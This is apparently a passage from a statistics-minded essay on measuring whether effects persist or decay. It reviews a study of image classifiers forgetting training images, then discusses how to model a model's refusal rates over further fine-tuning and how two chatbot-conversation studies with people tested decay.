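In *Not All Forgetting Is Equal*, Daga and Ramu (2026) fine-tuned two image classifiers on eye scans and on photographs of birds, and recorded after each epoch whether the classifier got each training image right. They then fitted an exponential decay curve to each image's record from the first correct answer onwards, with poor results.

Among images that the classifiers forgot at least once, the curves fit the scores no better than each image's own average did. Across all images, the curves appeared to explain between 52% and 77% of the variation because more than half of the images were never forgotten, and the calculation counted their flat records as perfect fits. Using a power function or a curve that levels off above zero hardly improved the fit. Only 0.1% to 0.8% of images were forgotten and stayed forgotten, the one pattern that a decay curve can represent.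 Most of the other images with any forgetting alternated between being forgotten and relearned, with a 2% to 5% chance per epoch of being forgotten and a 47% to 70% chance of being relearned.

This is a reason not to fit a separate decay curve to each prompt's passes and fails, but it is a weaker objection to fitting curves to averages. If every item switches between right and wrong with constant probabilities, the share that is right follows exactly the levelling-off curve above, even though no single item does. The classifiers were also more likely to relearn images because they kept training on the ones they had forgotten. Customer-service conversations contain no refusals of harmful requests to relearn from, so a refusal lost during further training on them may be less likely to return. A tester can check this before choosing a curve by measuring how often failed prompts later pass.

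The images' fitted rates agreed moderately between runs with different seeds (rank correlations of 0.37 to 0.59). Some images were consistently more vulnerable than others, which supports giving each prompt its own term in a growth model.

### Follow-ups with people

*General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (Mahjabin and Baten, 2026) shows how to test persistence directly in people. In the study, 400 people talked to a chatbot about either the limits of their own knowledge or an unrelated subject. They filled in a questionnaire on intellectual humility before the conversation, straight after it and two weeks later. The equation has the same terms as the one above, with a random intercept for each person. Time zero is before the conversation, so b1 is the difference between the groups at the outset, which was close to zero, and b3 is the effect of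 the conversation.

The effect was 0.187 points on a seven-point scale both straight after the conversation and two weeks later. Mahjabin and Baten tested the difference between the two effects, which is the right test for decay. The difference was −0.0005, with a 95% interval from −0.092 to 0.091. They correctly report no detectable decay, but the interval is also consistent with the effect having shrunk or grown by almost half. Estimating persistence takes more data than detecting an effect, because it requires a precise estimate of the difference between two uncertain effects.

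*Interactions with large language models increase support for refugees* (Bashardoust, Bykanova and colleagues, 2026) tested each time point separately, which can mislead. In the third experiment, people who had played a refugee in a conversation with a chatbot scored 7.7 points higher than a control group on a 100-point measure of support for refugees, and 5.9 points higher two weeks later. Only the first difference was statistically significant. On support for refugee policies, the difference was 7.6 points at first and 9.6 later, and neither was significant after correction for multiple tests. The paper describes the later effects as weaker, but one fell and the other rose, both by less than the standard error of a single estimate. An effect that is significant at one checkpoint and not at the next may not have changed, so finding out whether it did requires testing the change itself, for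 example with b3.
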